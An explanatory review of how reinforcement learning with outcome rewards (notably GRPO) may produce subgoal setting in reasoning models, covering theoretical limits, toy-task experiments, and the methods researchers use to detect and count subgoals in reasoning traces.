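# Emergent subgoal setting in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning

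## The question and the terms it uses

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and each update makes responses that ended correctly more probable. The working often contains intermediate goals, checks on results and abandoned attempts, although the reward depends only on the final answer. Subgoal setting is called emergent when it appears without being directly rewarded. Researchers disagree about its origin. Reinforcement learning may teach a model to break problems into parts, may combine weaker skills into this habit, or may only bring out what the model had already learned from its training text.

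### One puzzle, solved twice

Countdown is an arithmetic game in which a player combines given numbers with the four basic operations to reach a target. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, a study of why some models gain more than others from reinforcement learning, give the example of making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Suppose the player must use every number exactly once. A model might write this:

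> 25 + 30 + 3 + 4 = 62, which is too high. 25 + 30 − 3 × 4 = 43, which is still too high. 25 + 3 + 4 = 32, but that leaves out the 30. Adding isn't working, so let me subtract first. 30 − 25 = 5, 5 + 3 = 8, and 8 × 4 = 32. That uses all four numbers.

Or it might write this:

> 32 is 8 times 4, so I need 8 from the other three. 25 + 3 = 28 and 30 − 28 = 2, so that grouping doesn't work. Instead, I can start with 30 − 25 = 5, and 5 + 3 = 8. So (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32.

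A program that checks only the answer would score the two traces the same. Four terms describe how they differ in getting there. *Subgoal setting* means stating an intermediate target before working on it. Only the second trace does this, with "I need 8 from the other three". *Backward chaining* means reasoning from the desired result to what must hold for it. The same sentence does this too, since the 8 comes from breaking down 32. A trace can also set a subgoal while working forwards, as in "First isolate x in one equation, then substitute it into the other".

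*Verification* means checking a result already obtained against a known condition, as in "too high" and "leaves out the 30" in the first trace and "which is not 8" in the second. *Backtracking* means explicitly abandoning a line of reasoning and trying another, as in "Adding is not getting me there" and "Wrong grouping". The first trace contains plenty of both but no subgoal, so a response can verify and backtrack repeatedly without breaking the problem into parts.

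Setting a subgoal reduces the number of sequences to search. A player who keeps picking two numbers and combining them chooses from six pairs, then three, then one. Each pair has six possible results, because the order matters in subtraction and division. That makes 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences, many of them equivalent. Fixing "times 4" as the last step leaves three numbers and 108 sequences. The saving depends on a good guess, and if 8 had been out of reach, the search would have been wasted. In *Human Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1971) put this kind of selective search at the centre of their theory of human thinking. They argued that people compare their present position with the goal, choose an operation that reduces the difference, and return to an earlier position when they get into serious trouble.

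### How developers make a reasoning model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text. The Olmo 3 models, released with all their training data, were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). A *base model* has been pretrained but not yet fine-tuned on instructions or trained with reinforcement learning.

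*Mid-training* is a late stage of pretraining on selected data, often including worked solutions and reasoning text that other models generated. The term has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out. *OctoThinker* (2025) describes the stage as using less computation and data than pretraining but more than post-training, and lists preparation for post-training among its purposes. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens. A model called "base" has often been through mid-training already.

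*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually pairs of a prompt and the response that the developer wants. If those responses contain subgoals, the model learns to write subgoals by imitation, and their appearance needs no further explanation. A *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a model writes before its final answer. An *outcome reward* depends on the final answer, and sometimes on the format of the output, but not on the intermediate steps. *Zero RL* is reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on example solutions. The "zero" refers only to the missing fine-tuning stage. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Zero RL is well suited to studying emergence because the model is given no example solutions between pretraining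 and the reward.

### What the reward scores

Much of this work uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model samples a group of answers, and a checker gives each one a reward r. The algorithm then converts the reward into an *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse the answer did than the rest of its group:

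A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question when training R1-Zero. If 4 of the 16 are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433, when the divisor is the full group size, as in the formula in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026). Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers that of the tokens in the wrong ones.

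A correct answer counts for more when correct answers are rare. If only one of the 16 were correct, it would get about +3.87 and the others −0.26 each. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. A bonus for correct formatting likewise has no effect once every answer earns it.

With an outcome reward, GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. In a correct answer, the words "I need 8 from the other three" get +1.73, as do every comma and any arithmetic slip that the model corrected. If another answer sets the same subgoal and then miscalculates, its subgoal gets −0.58. Subgoals are not rewarded directly, so a subgoal can gain only by turning up more often in correct answers than in wrong ones. Suppose 5 of the 16 answers set the subgoal and 3 of those are correct, while only 1 of the other 11 is. The advantages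 of the five sum to about +4.0 and those of the eleven to about −4.0, so on balance the update favours the subgoal.

This is a design choice, and *DeepSeekMath* also tried *process supervision*, in which a second model scores each step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that step onwards. A good subgoal could then receive credit of its own, which would make its spread much easier to explain.

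### Learned, composed or elicited

Suppose a base model hardly ever writes statements like "I need 8 from the other three", but does so routinely after reinforcement learning. On the *learned* account, training created the behaviour. On the *composed* account, the base model could already perform the separate steps (factor 32, search for a target among three numbers when told to), and training combined them. On the *elicited* account, the base model could already perform the whole behaviour, and training made it more frequent.

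These accounts lead to different expectations, several of which involve *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves a problem, while pass@k at a large k roughly indicates whether the model can solve it at all.

| Account | The base model | The training run | A change in the pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Writes no subgoals, even over many samples and with helpful prompts | Subgoals appear from nothing; the model comes to solve problems it never solved before | Removing examples of subgoal setting may delay the behaviour but does not prevent it |
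| Composed | Performs each piece on request but does not connect them | The pieces stay about as good as they were; new combinations appear, and pass@k rises at small and large k | Removing a piece blocks the behaviour; removing examples of the finished combination need not |
| Elicited | Sometimes sets subgoals unasked, or does so after a suitable prompt or opening | An existing behaviour becomes more common; pass@1 rises much more than pass@k at large k | More or fewer examples of subgoal setting lead to more or less of it after training |

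The boundaries are less firm than they look in a table. No finite number of samples can distinguish a behaviour with zero probability from a very rare one, and at a large enough k a model will also get some answers right by luck. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) puts a solution that turns up once in 100,000 attempts in the same category as one that turns up once in five, but grants that they are very different problems for training. When a behaviour is very rare, "bringing out" and "teaching" begin to look like the same process.

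Qu's own view is that the answer depends on the base model and the task. He proposes measuring, before training, how often the model produces complete solutions and how reliably it performs each component skill in isolation. If both are high, reinforcement learning amplifies what the model can already do, which is close to the elicited account. If the model performs the component skills reliably but rarely produces complete solutions, the result is the composed case. If both are low, the model lacks some of the skills and would have to learn them, which Qu expects to be difficult with an outcome reward alone.

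He tried this on three small models and two operations on strings of five digits, one rotating the string and one adding 3 to its first digit. Models that had practised only the rotation solved no mixed problems before or after GRPO. Models that had practised both operations, but never together, performed each almost perfectly, but before GRPO they solved none of the 150 mixed test problems in 64 attempts at each. GRPO left two of these three models at zero and raised the third, Gemma-3-1B, to a pass@1 of 48 per cent. This may be because Gemma could already solve a few mixed problems; according to the training logs, before GRPO it had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 tries. Its improvement therefore looks like composition if one samples the test problems, but like amplification of a very rare success if one samples the training prompts. A toy task is limited evidence,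 but the result does show that a model can perform two operations well without being able to combine them, and that the conclusion about what GRPO did can depend on which problems one samples.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) is more favorable to the composed account. It found that fine-tuning a model on the separate skills prepared it for reinforcement learning better than the same amount of fine-tuning on the combined task did.

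Testing the last column of the table requires retraining a model on altered text, which is expensive and requires access to the original data. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, did this with Olmo 3 by replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout a mid-training mixture. When they then started a response with "Chicken", the retrained model went on to reason through the problem. We would expect this sort of dependence on data if the elicited account were right, although the edit changed what triggers the reasoning, not whether the model could reason.

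### Why "without being taught" is hard to establish

The phrase means both that nobody rewarded subgoal setting and that nobody showed the model any examples of it. The first claim is easy to confirm by reading the reward function. The second is harder to confirm because it covers all of the model's training text, and textbooks, forums and lecture notes are full of worked solutions in which the writer says what they need before working it out. As Wang and colleagues put it, seeing a behaviour after training does not establish that the ability was absent beforehand.

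The base model behind R1-Zero was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text added deliberately. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges, however, that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the large share of mathematics and code exposed the model to a significant volume of reasoning traces. It is less clear how common such material is elsewhere. Gandhi and colleagues searched 200,000 documents from two mathematical pretraining collections and found that behaviours such as backtracking and verification were infrequent. This is only weak evidence against the idea that models see these behaviours constantly, because something rare in each document can still occur a great many times in trillions of tokens.

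Since then, developers have begun to train the habit in deliberately. Ettinger and colleagues included in Olmo 3's mid-training a set of synthetic traces aimed at seven thinking skills, among them goal management, backward chaining and backtracking, partly because earlier work had linked such skills to better results from reinforcement learning. The traces were generated by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Because o4-mini is itself a reasoning model, some of Olmo 3's training data came from a model that had already been through the same kind of training. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a mid-training mixture of 1.15 trillion tokens, about 80 per cent of it synthetic. Traces made to prepare the model for reinforcement learning supply roughly half of the reasoning portion. Although zero RL on a base model of this sort still involves no fine-tuning on solutions, it would be odd to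 call the result untaught.

Ettinger and colleagues took the usual precaution of removing overlaps between their reinforcement learning problems and the earlier training data. This stops a model from benefiting from problems it has already seen, but it leaves every demonstration of method in place, so it does not help here either. Olmo 3 is unusual in being open to inspection. Ettinger and colleagues note that most research on reinforcement learning with checkable answers had started from models whose developers published the weights but not the pretraining and mid-training data. Outsiders cannot check whether the text used to train those models contained subgoals, and have to infer it from how the base model behaves.

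## What a reward for correct answers can and cannot teach

Reinforcement learning works only with the answers that the model itself produces, whatever its training text contained. Theorists have asked which habits a reward for correct answers can strengthen under this restriction, and what the model must already be able to do.

### Traces that the model never samples

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known argument for a limit on what this training can teach. It defines a model's *support* on a question as the set of correct responses that have a probability above zero. The model never samples a response with probability zero, so no GRPO update can raise its probability, and the trained model's support must lie within the base model's. As k goes to infinity, the trained model's pass@k therefore cannot exceed the base model's.

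Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem, taken literally, does not apply to any actual language model. A language model's final layer gives every token a probability above zero, so every possible response is in the support from the start. The conclusion about pass@k is then uninformative too, because pass@k approaches 1 as k grows, both before and after training.

Wu and colleagues therefore replace zero with a small threshold, such as one in 10,000, below which a response is unlikely to appear during training. They derive an upper limit on the probability of such a response after an update. The limit contains the term √(2δ), where δ measures how far training has already moved the model from the base model. At δ = 0.01 this term is 0.14, so the limit allows a response to go from practically unseen to one answer in seven. The limit is tight only for a model that has hardly changed.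 Developers often add a penalty to keep δ small, but Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that training against a rule-based checker can do without this penalty.

The argument also treats each response as a single unit, whereas a model builds it step by step. Suppose that a solution takes 20 steps and that the base model makes the right choice at each step half the time. It will write the whole solution about once in a million attempts, so a researcher who samples 1,000 answers will almost certainly not see it, even though each step is common. Now suppose that training on easier problems raises the chance of each right choice to 90 per cent. The model will then write the whole solution about once in eight attempts, even if it never appeared in training, because the updates changed parameters that the model uses on many problems, including hard ones.

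The support argument makes it unlikely that a reward will directly strengthen a very rare trace. It leaves open the possibility that training assembles a new trace from common steps, as the composed account requires. Heavy sampling doesn't rule out a trace either. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures in a row, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the chance of success on each attempt is below about one in 2,700.

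They also work out an ideal case, in which training reaches a given accuracy on a question while changing the base model as little as possible. In that case, training multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor. If 75 per cent of the base model's correct answers state a subgoal, so will 75 per cent of the trained model's correct answers. This is the purest form of the elicited account, because the trained model makes fewer mistakes but its correct answers are the ones the base model would have given.

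### How GRPO treats a habit

Real training works through small updates on small groups of answers. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, derived what GRPO does to any feature that a trace either has or lacks, such as "states a subgoal". Suppose the model samples G answers to a question and n of them are correct. The feature appears in k+ of the correct answers and k− of the wrong ones. With a reward of 1 or 0, the group mean is n/G and the standard deviation is √(n(G − n))/G, which gives these advantages:

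correct answer: +√((G − n)/n)

wrong answer: −√(n/(G − n))

Adding up the advantages of all the answers that have the feature gives

k+ × √((G − n)/n) − k− × √(n/(G − n)) = √(n(G − n)) × (k+/n − k−/(G − n))

The square root on the right is positive whenever the group contains both correct and wrong answers, so the sign of the bracket determines the direction of the update. The bracket is the frequency of the feature among correct answers minus its frequency among wrong ones.

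Suppose a model gives 16 answers, 4 of them correct. If 3 correct answers and 3 wrong ones state a subgoal, the share of correct answers with a subgoal minus the share of wrong answers with one is 3/4 − 3/12 = +0.5, and GRPO makes subgoals more common. If 3 correct answers and 10 wrong ones state a subgoal, the difference is 3/4 − 10/12, or about −0.08, and GRPO makes subgoals slightly rarer, even though most of the correct answers contain one. This happens because the model did better without subgoals. One of the 3 answers without a subgoal was correct, compared with 3 of the 13 with one.

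Once a habit appears in every answer, GRPO stops reinforcing it, because the bracket is then 1 − 1 = 0. The bracket measures only association, so GRPO also reinforces subgoals that contribute nothing if they tend to accompany something useful.

One group of 16 answers is weak evidence even of an association. If half of all answers state a subgoal and doing so is unrelated to correctness, the bracket still has a standard deviation of about 0.29 across groups with 4 correct answers. A value of −0.08 matters only if it persists over many questions.

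The derivation leaves out several details of the algorithm, and one of them can reverse the result. Standard GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a token in a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty than one in a short wrong answer. Suppose that, in the second case above, the ten wrong answers with subgoals are twice as long as the correct answers. The penalty on each of their subgoals halves, and the sum of the advantages changes from −0.58 to +2.3. GRPO would then reinforce subgoal setting even though it is associated with wrong answers. Liu and colleagues identified this bias and proposed a version of GRPO without the division by length. Their version also drops the division by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the update but not the sign of the bracket.

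A simpler method is to sample answers, discard the wrong ones and fine-tune the model on the rest. If a correct answer contains a needless subgoal, or a faulty step that happened to do no harm, the model learns to imitate that too. Abdulsalam and colleagues suggest that this is why fine-tuning produced many more invalid shortcuts than GRPO did in their experiments with an artificial rewriting system.

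However, the contrast depends on small samples. When a model has only a few correct answers to copy, it can learn a bad step from a single answer that was correct by luck. They show that with unlimited samples and very small updates, fine-tuning on correct answers moves the model in the same direction as reinforcement learning. In the second case, for example, the model states subgoals in 13 of 16 answers (81 per cent) but in only 75 per cent of the correct ones, so a model that imitates the correct answers faithfully will also state subgoals slightly less often.

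### When the right step loses

A solution needs many right steps, and a reward must favour each of them. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) studied when a reward does this. Their analysis centres on the *task-advantage ratio*, which is the chance of a correct final answer if the model takes a given step, divided by the chance if it does not. The ratio for stating a subgoal would be (3/6)/(1/10) = 5 in the first case above and (3/13)/(1/3) = 0.69 in the second. They prove that, in training on correct answers only, the expected update strengthens a step when its ratio is above 1 and weakens it when the ratio is below 1.

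The model in their theory has a fixed set of operations, each of which it already performs perfectly, and training changes only which operation it chooses at each position. If the right operation always has a ratio of at least 1 + α, for some fixed α above zero, and every wrong one has a ratio below 1, training finds the right sequence in a number of updates that grows roughly with the square of the sequence's length. This condition holds, for example, if the model recovers from any wrong step half the time, because the right step then doubles the chance of success.

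Parity problems lack this structure. The model reads a row of +1s and −1s and must multiply the numbers at certain positions, without being told which. At each position it either includes the number or skips it. A single wrong choice makes the final answer no better than a coin toss, so a right choice helps only if all the others are right too. For a model that starts by choosing at random among d positions, α is 1/2^(d−1). With 20 positions, a right choice improves the chance of success by about one part in 500,000, and the time needed to learn from such a weak signal grows exponentially with d. Barzilai and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in ordinary reasoning, where wrong steps usually do lower the chance of success. They leave open how to measure the ratio in a real model.

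A still simpler example shows that training can steer a model away from the right first step even when the model often takes it. The prompt is 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits, each 1 or 2. The checker always accepts "1, 1", and accepts "2, 2" only if the prompt was 1. Suppose the model initially writes 1 with probability p at each position. If it starts with 1, it succeeds with probability p. If it starts with 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. Starting with 1 is therefore better only if p is above one third. At p = 0.4, starting with 1 succeeds 40 per cent of the time and starting with 2 succeeds 30 per cent, so training reaches perfect accuracy. At p = 0.3, the figures are 30 and 35 per cent, and training settles on "2, 2", which is right half the time.

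Training moves the weaker model in this example away from the perfect solution, even though the model already writes that solution in 9 per cent of its answers. For subgoals, this means that a model too unreliable to carry out its plans may learn to stop planning, because a rough guess does better than a good plan badly carried out.

### Why intermediate steps help at all

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A problem may need more steps in sequence than those layers can carry out. The model can write down an intermediate result, read it back as input and continue from there, so a longer trace lets it carry out more steps.

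In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for a task with two separate chains of points linked by arrows. Given all the arrows in any order and a starting point, the model must name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. For any fixed number of layers, some chains are too long for a transformer to give the answer reliably in one step. However, a transformer with one layer can solve the task almost perfectly if it writes down each point as it follows the chain. The proof of the one-step limit assumes that the network stores its parameters with limited precision. It also assumes the widely believed conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of problems that simple circuits can solve, are different.

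Writing out intermediate steps can also help when a model could in principle answer without them. A small transformer can represent the parity of a row of numbers without writing anything down, but learning to do so takes an impractical number of examples. By contrast, learning to update a running product step by step is easy. In the parity experiments in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025), the obstacle was the number of examples needed, not the size of the network.

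### What the training problems must contain

A reward for correct answers may not teach a model to write intermediate steps, even when those steps are useful. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that it does in their chain task. The main condition is that the training set includes enough easy problems, in which the starting point is close to the end of the chain. The model then learns to move forward one point at a time from any starting point, including at distances from the end that never occurred in training. The training time this takes grows with the square of the chain's length. If every problem starts further from the end than some fixed fraction of the chain, the model barely changes, even after a training time that grows exponentially with the chain's length.

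This is an effect of the task-advantage ratio. An untrained model that starts far from the end will almost certainly jump to an unrelated point on the way, after which it is equally likely to finish on either chain, so its first step hardly affects the reward. When it starts close to the end, a forward step often leads straight to the right answer.

A model can earn nearly full reward even if it mostly steps backwards and wanders for a long time before reaching the right end. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training nevertheless leads to the direct route, but their proof makes many simplifying assumptions. The transformer has one layer and a linear form of attention (the mechanism by which a transformer selects which earlier tokens to use), and only the attention is trained. The most important assumption is that the model already prefers forward steps to backward ones before training begins.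 The theorem therefore explains how training turns a weak preference into a reliable procedure, but not where the preference comes from. It also requires the harder training problems to start far from the end, though Ran-Milo and colleagues suspect the result holds without this condition.

They then tested the role of easy problems by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model from Alibaba, on systems of arithmetic equations, with a reward for the final answer and its format. When trained only on problems of complexity 15, the model reached 52.9 per cent accuracy on test problems of the same complexity. It reached 96.2 per cent after training on an even mix of complexities from 1 to 15, and still reached 91.6 per cent when the mix stopped at complexity 10. Training on very easy problems alone also failed.

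In a version where the relevant equations formed a single chain, a language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions by the trained model as first tracing the chain backwards from the unknown and then calculating forwards. The reward did not require this method, which is called backward chaining. But Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had already been trained on many worked solutions, so reinforcement learning may have selected a procedure the model could already use.

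Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the training data in a different way in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. Their model receives a starting state and a list of operations, which it must apply in order. It can already apply any single operation almost perfectly, but has to learn which one comes next. They assume that applying the operations in the wrong order almost never gives the right result, so a correct answer is good evidence of correct steps. They prove that an outcome reward is enough up to a certain number of operations. For problems well beyond that length, the learning signal is exponentially small at the start of training. Fine-tuning on worked steps avoids this problem because it corrects each step separately.

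Mixing short and long problems removes the barrier for the outcome reward as well. The model uses the same attention to find the next operation in a list of any length, so practice on short lists improves its performance on longer ones. This is a proved case of what the 20-step example suggested, that a model can learn to produce long solutions it had almost no chance of sampling at first. If each length in the mixture is only a few times the previous one, the model improves steadily from one length to the next. If the gaps are much larger, accuracy on the longer problems stays near zero for a long time and then rises abruptly. The ability would seem to appear suddenly to someone who tested only those problems, even though the underlying skill had been improving throughout.

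### When worked solutions are rare in pretraining

These theories start with a model that can perform the single steps, whereas Tsilivis and colleagues start with one that has seen complete worked solutions, but only rarely. They pretrain it on parity problems, some with the running product written out and the rest with just the answer, and it learns to imitate that mixture. If 1 per cent of the examples are worked out, the model works out 1 per cent of its answers, nearly all of them correctly, and guesses the rest, getting half of them right.

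Suppose that the model now trains repeatedly on its own correct answers. Worked answers pass the check twice as often as guesses, so the odds of a worked answer double in each round. They start at 1 to 99 and reach 64 to 99 after six rounds, which is a probability of 39 per cent. If the model always picks its most likely next token, it switches from guessing to working things out when this probability reaches one third, so its accuracy is now perfect. Before training, the same way of choosing tokens would have produced only guesses. A behaviour can thus be absent from a model's most likely answers and still become the most likely one after only a few rounds of training.

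In this account the reward makes a rare kind of answer common but teaches the model nothing about parity. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that this works efficiently as long as worked examples are not exponentially rare in the length of the row. This weak requirement may explain why such training succeeds from so many base models. The proof covers simple linear models and a reward that checks every written step, but transformers showed the same pattern in experiments with a reward for the final answer alone. In their experiments on 7-digit multiplication with 10 per cent worked examples, the model did not learn the worked method in any of three pretraining runs, so reinforcement learning had nothing to amplify and could not make up for it.

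## How subgoals are identified and counted in reasoning traces

Someone has to decide whether a real reasoning trace states a subgoal, although the theories above treat the answer as obvious. Most claims that subgoals emerge during training depend on how this is decided. The methods range from searching for a few words to drawing a graph of the whole trace. An invented example shows how much they differ. The problem is to find the area of a rectangle with perimeter 34 and diagonal 13.

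> (1) Step 1: write down what we know. 2a + 2b = 34 and a² + b² = 169.
> (2) The area is ab, so to find it I first need a + b.
> (3) a + b = 17.
> (4) Next, I need two numbers that add up to 17 and whose squares add up to 169.
> (5) 7 and 10 give 49 + 100 = 149, which is not 169.
> (6) Guessing could take a while, so I'll square the sum instead.
> (7) 17² = 289 = 169 + 2ab, so ab = 60.
> (8) Check: 5 and 12 multiply to 60, add up to 17, and 25 + 144 = 169.
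> (9) The area is 60.

Under the definitions given earlier, sentences 2 and 4 count as subgoal setting, and sentence 2 also counts as backward chaining. Sentences 5 and 8 count as verification, and sentence 6 as backtracking.

### Keyword counts

The easiest method is to count telltale words. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, a study of zero RL on ten base models, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) counted keywords in the responses of DeepSeek-Math-7B during training, including "recheck", "rethink", "try again", "wait", "alternatively", "retry" and "however". The keywords stayed rare and hardly changed in frequency, while the reasoning behaviours identified in the responses using a language model rose markedly. Zeng and colleagues concluded that keywords are only weakly related to behaviours such as reflection and verification. The invented trace contains none of these seven keywords, although it includes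 one instance of backtracking and two checks.

Their comparison treats the language model's labels as correct, however, and two of their examples are doubtful. They cite one response as backtracking without any of the keywords, but it contains "Let's try again". In another, the supposed verification is calculating a dot product and two vector lengths to find an angle. The response calculates each of these only once, so a stricter reader would call this ordinary working. Keyword searches probably miss many cases, but the language model may also label checks that are not there. The test is also weak evidence about subgoals, because the keywords are signs of second thoughts rather than planning.

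### Language models as judges

A more common method is to give each trace to a second language model, the *judge*, with a description of the behaviours to look for. Gandhi and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and asked it a separate question about each of four behaviours in every trace. They included examples in each question, asked for the number of distinct occurrences, and reported the average per trace. Their sample phrase for subgoal setting is "To solve this, we first need to...".

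Zeng and colleagues used the larger GPT-4o and a single prompt for all the behaviours. They considered backward chaining irrelevant to their mathematics problems and replaced it with *enumeration*, which means working through all the possible cases. They report the share of responses that contain each behaviour at least once. In the prompt, they describe the behaviours as beneficial, tell the judge to "actively identify and emphasize" them, and invite it to add others. The judge is allowed to return an empty list, but this wording could well bias it towards finding something. *AALC* (2025), a paper on making reasoning more concise, uses nearly the same prompt and makes the same substitution. Any similarity between the two papers' results might be partly due to the shared prompt.

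In *Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 first split each trace into consecutive steps that reproduce the original text exactly when joined. It then gave each step one of eight labels: the four behaviours, problem setup, forward reasoning, final answer, or a last category for steps that add nothing new. The labelling rules are stricter than those in the other two prompts. A step counts as subgoal setting only if the reasoning model states an intermediate target before working on it, and calculating an intermediate result counts as forward reasoning. A step whose conclusion has already appeared goes into the last category even if it looks like a check, so a check that only confirms an earlier result may not be counted as verification.

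### Three totals from one trace

These prompts use three different counting rules, which give different totals for the rectangle problem:

| Behaviour | Every instance | Once per response | One label for each of the 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal setting | 2 | 1 | 1 (11%) |
| Backward chaining | 1 | 1 | 1 (11%) |
| Verification | 2 | 1 | 2 (22%) |
| Backtracking | 1 | 1 | 1 (11%) |

The last column treats sentence 2 as backward chaining. If the judge labelled it subgoal setting instead, the share of subgoals would double to 22 per cent and backward chaining would fall to zero. Of the other four steps, sentence 1 is problem setup, sentences 3 and 7 are forward reasoning, and sentence 9 repeats the answer given in sentence 7.

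The direction of a change can also depend on the counting rule. Suppose that after training the model takes 27 steps on the same problem and sets one more subgoal. The count of every instance rises from 2 to 3, the once-per-response figure stays at 1, and the share of steps falls from 1 in 9 to 2 in 27, or from 11 to 7 per cent. Three papers using different rules could therefore correctly report that subgoal setting had increased, stayed the same or declined.

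Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, used Meta's Llama 3.3 to annotate reasoning traces with the four behaviours described by Gandhi and colleagues, then trained a classifier to tell which of two models had written each trace. For one pair of models on graduate-level science questions, the classifier was 50 per cent accurate, no better than guessing, when it was given only which behaviours were present, and 93 per cent accurate when it was given how often each occurred. On a coding test with the same two models, presence gave 86 per cent accuracy and frequency gave 65. Neither presence nor frequency is therefore always more informative, even with the same judge and the same four categories.

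Figures from different papers are therefore not directly comparable. Pardinas and colleagues report that subgoal setting makes up 1.4 per cent of their trained model's steps, but subgoals are not necessarily rarer there than in a paper that finds them in half of all responses. If every 100-step trace contains one subgoal, subgoals make up 1 per cent of steps but appear in 100 per cent of responses. Trace length also affects the figures. Gandhi and colleagues cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, whereas Pardinas and colleagues allowed up to 32,000.

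### Strategic grams

Judges are expensive, and their labels can vary with the prompt. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a fixed list of phrases, called *strategic grams*, intended to capture the language that steers a solution, such as "let's try a different approach".

The method for finding strategic grams starts by extracting phrases of three to five words from a large collection of correct solutions. A second model turns each phrase into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm groups phrases with similar meanings into clusters. Each cluster's score is the share of solutions that contain at least one of its phrases, so a cluster found in 400 of 1,000 solutions scores 0.4, however often any one solution repeats it. Every phrase in the top 20 per cent of clusters becomes a strategic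 gram. Each token inside a strategic gram counts as a *planning token*, and all other tokens count as *execution tokens*.

Wang and colleagues expect steering phrases to appear in many solutions but only sparingly within each one. The three steps test only whether a phrase appears in many solutions, so common phrases unrelated to planning can also pass. The published list contains phrases that set subgoals, such as "the first step is" and "break down the problem". But Wang and colleagues define strategic grams to cover deduction and backtracking as well, and the list includes "therefore", "this implies that", "but wait" and "let me verify". It also includes single words such as "so" and "now", even though the procedure starts from phrases of at least three words. In the rectangle trace, the "so" before "ab = 60" would count as a planning token, although it only introduces the result of a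 calculation.

Planning tokens include much more than subgoals. If their variety increases during training, the model may be setting new kinds of subgoal, but it may equally be drawing conclusions or revising earlier reasoning in new ways.

Wang and colleagues checked the list by removing 30 per cent of the phrases at random. Their measure of variety followed almost the same curve over training, so the list evidently does not need to be complete. The check does not show that the phrases indicate planning, because a random cut barely changes the mix of planning, deduction and backtracking phrases. Removing all the deduction phrases would be a better test.

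### Graphs of a trace

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) turns each trace into a graph that shows what the model did with a subgoal after stating it, which a count of phrases or labels leaves out. The nodes are usually sentences, but a sentence whose clauses have different functions becomes two nodes. Each node gets one of eight labels, including planning, reasoning and reflection. Links run from earlier nodes to later ones and have 14 types. An "execute" link connects a plan to the step that carries it out, a "decompose" link to a more detailed plan, and a "backtrack" link to the alternative that replaces it.

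In the rectangle trace, sentence 4 and the second half of sentence 6 are both plans. A "backtrack" link joins them, and an "execute" link runs from sentence 6 to the algebra in sentence 7. A missing "execute" link would show that a plan was written but never carried out, which none of the three counting rules would reveal.

"Planning" is broader than subgoal setting, since a sentence that starts a check also counts as a planning node. The "decompose" link is closer to breaking a problem into parts, but it needs two levels of plan, so "I first need a + b" would not produce one by itself.

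Lee and colleagues compare their scheme with five earlier ones. Four work at the level of whole paragraphs, which is too coarse to pick out a subgoal stated in half a sentence. The fifth, Thought Anchors, sorts individual sentences into eight categories but has only one type of link, so it cannot distinguish carrying out a plan from replacing it.

### Where a subgoal begins

The heading "Step 1: write down what we know" announces a task before the model does it, which meets a loose definition of subgoal setting, but it may just be a formatting habit. The list of strategic grams includes "## step", so a heading with that marker counts as planning. Under the rules of Pardinas and colleagues, sentence 1 would count as problem setup.

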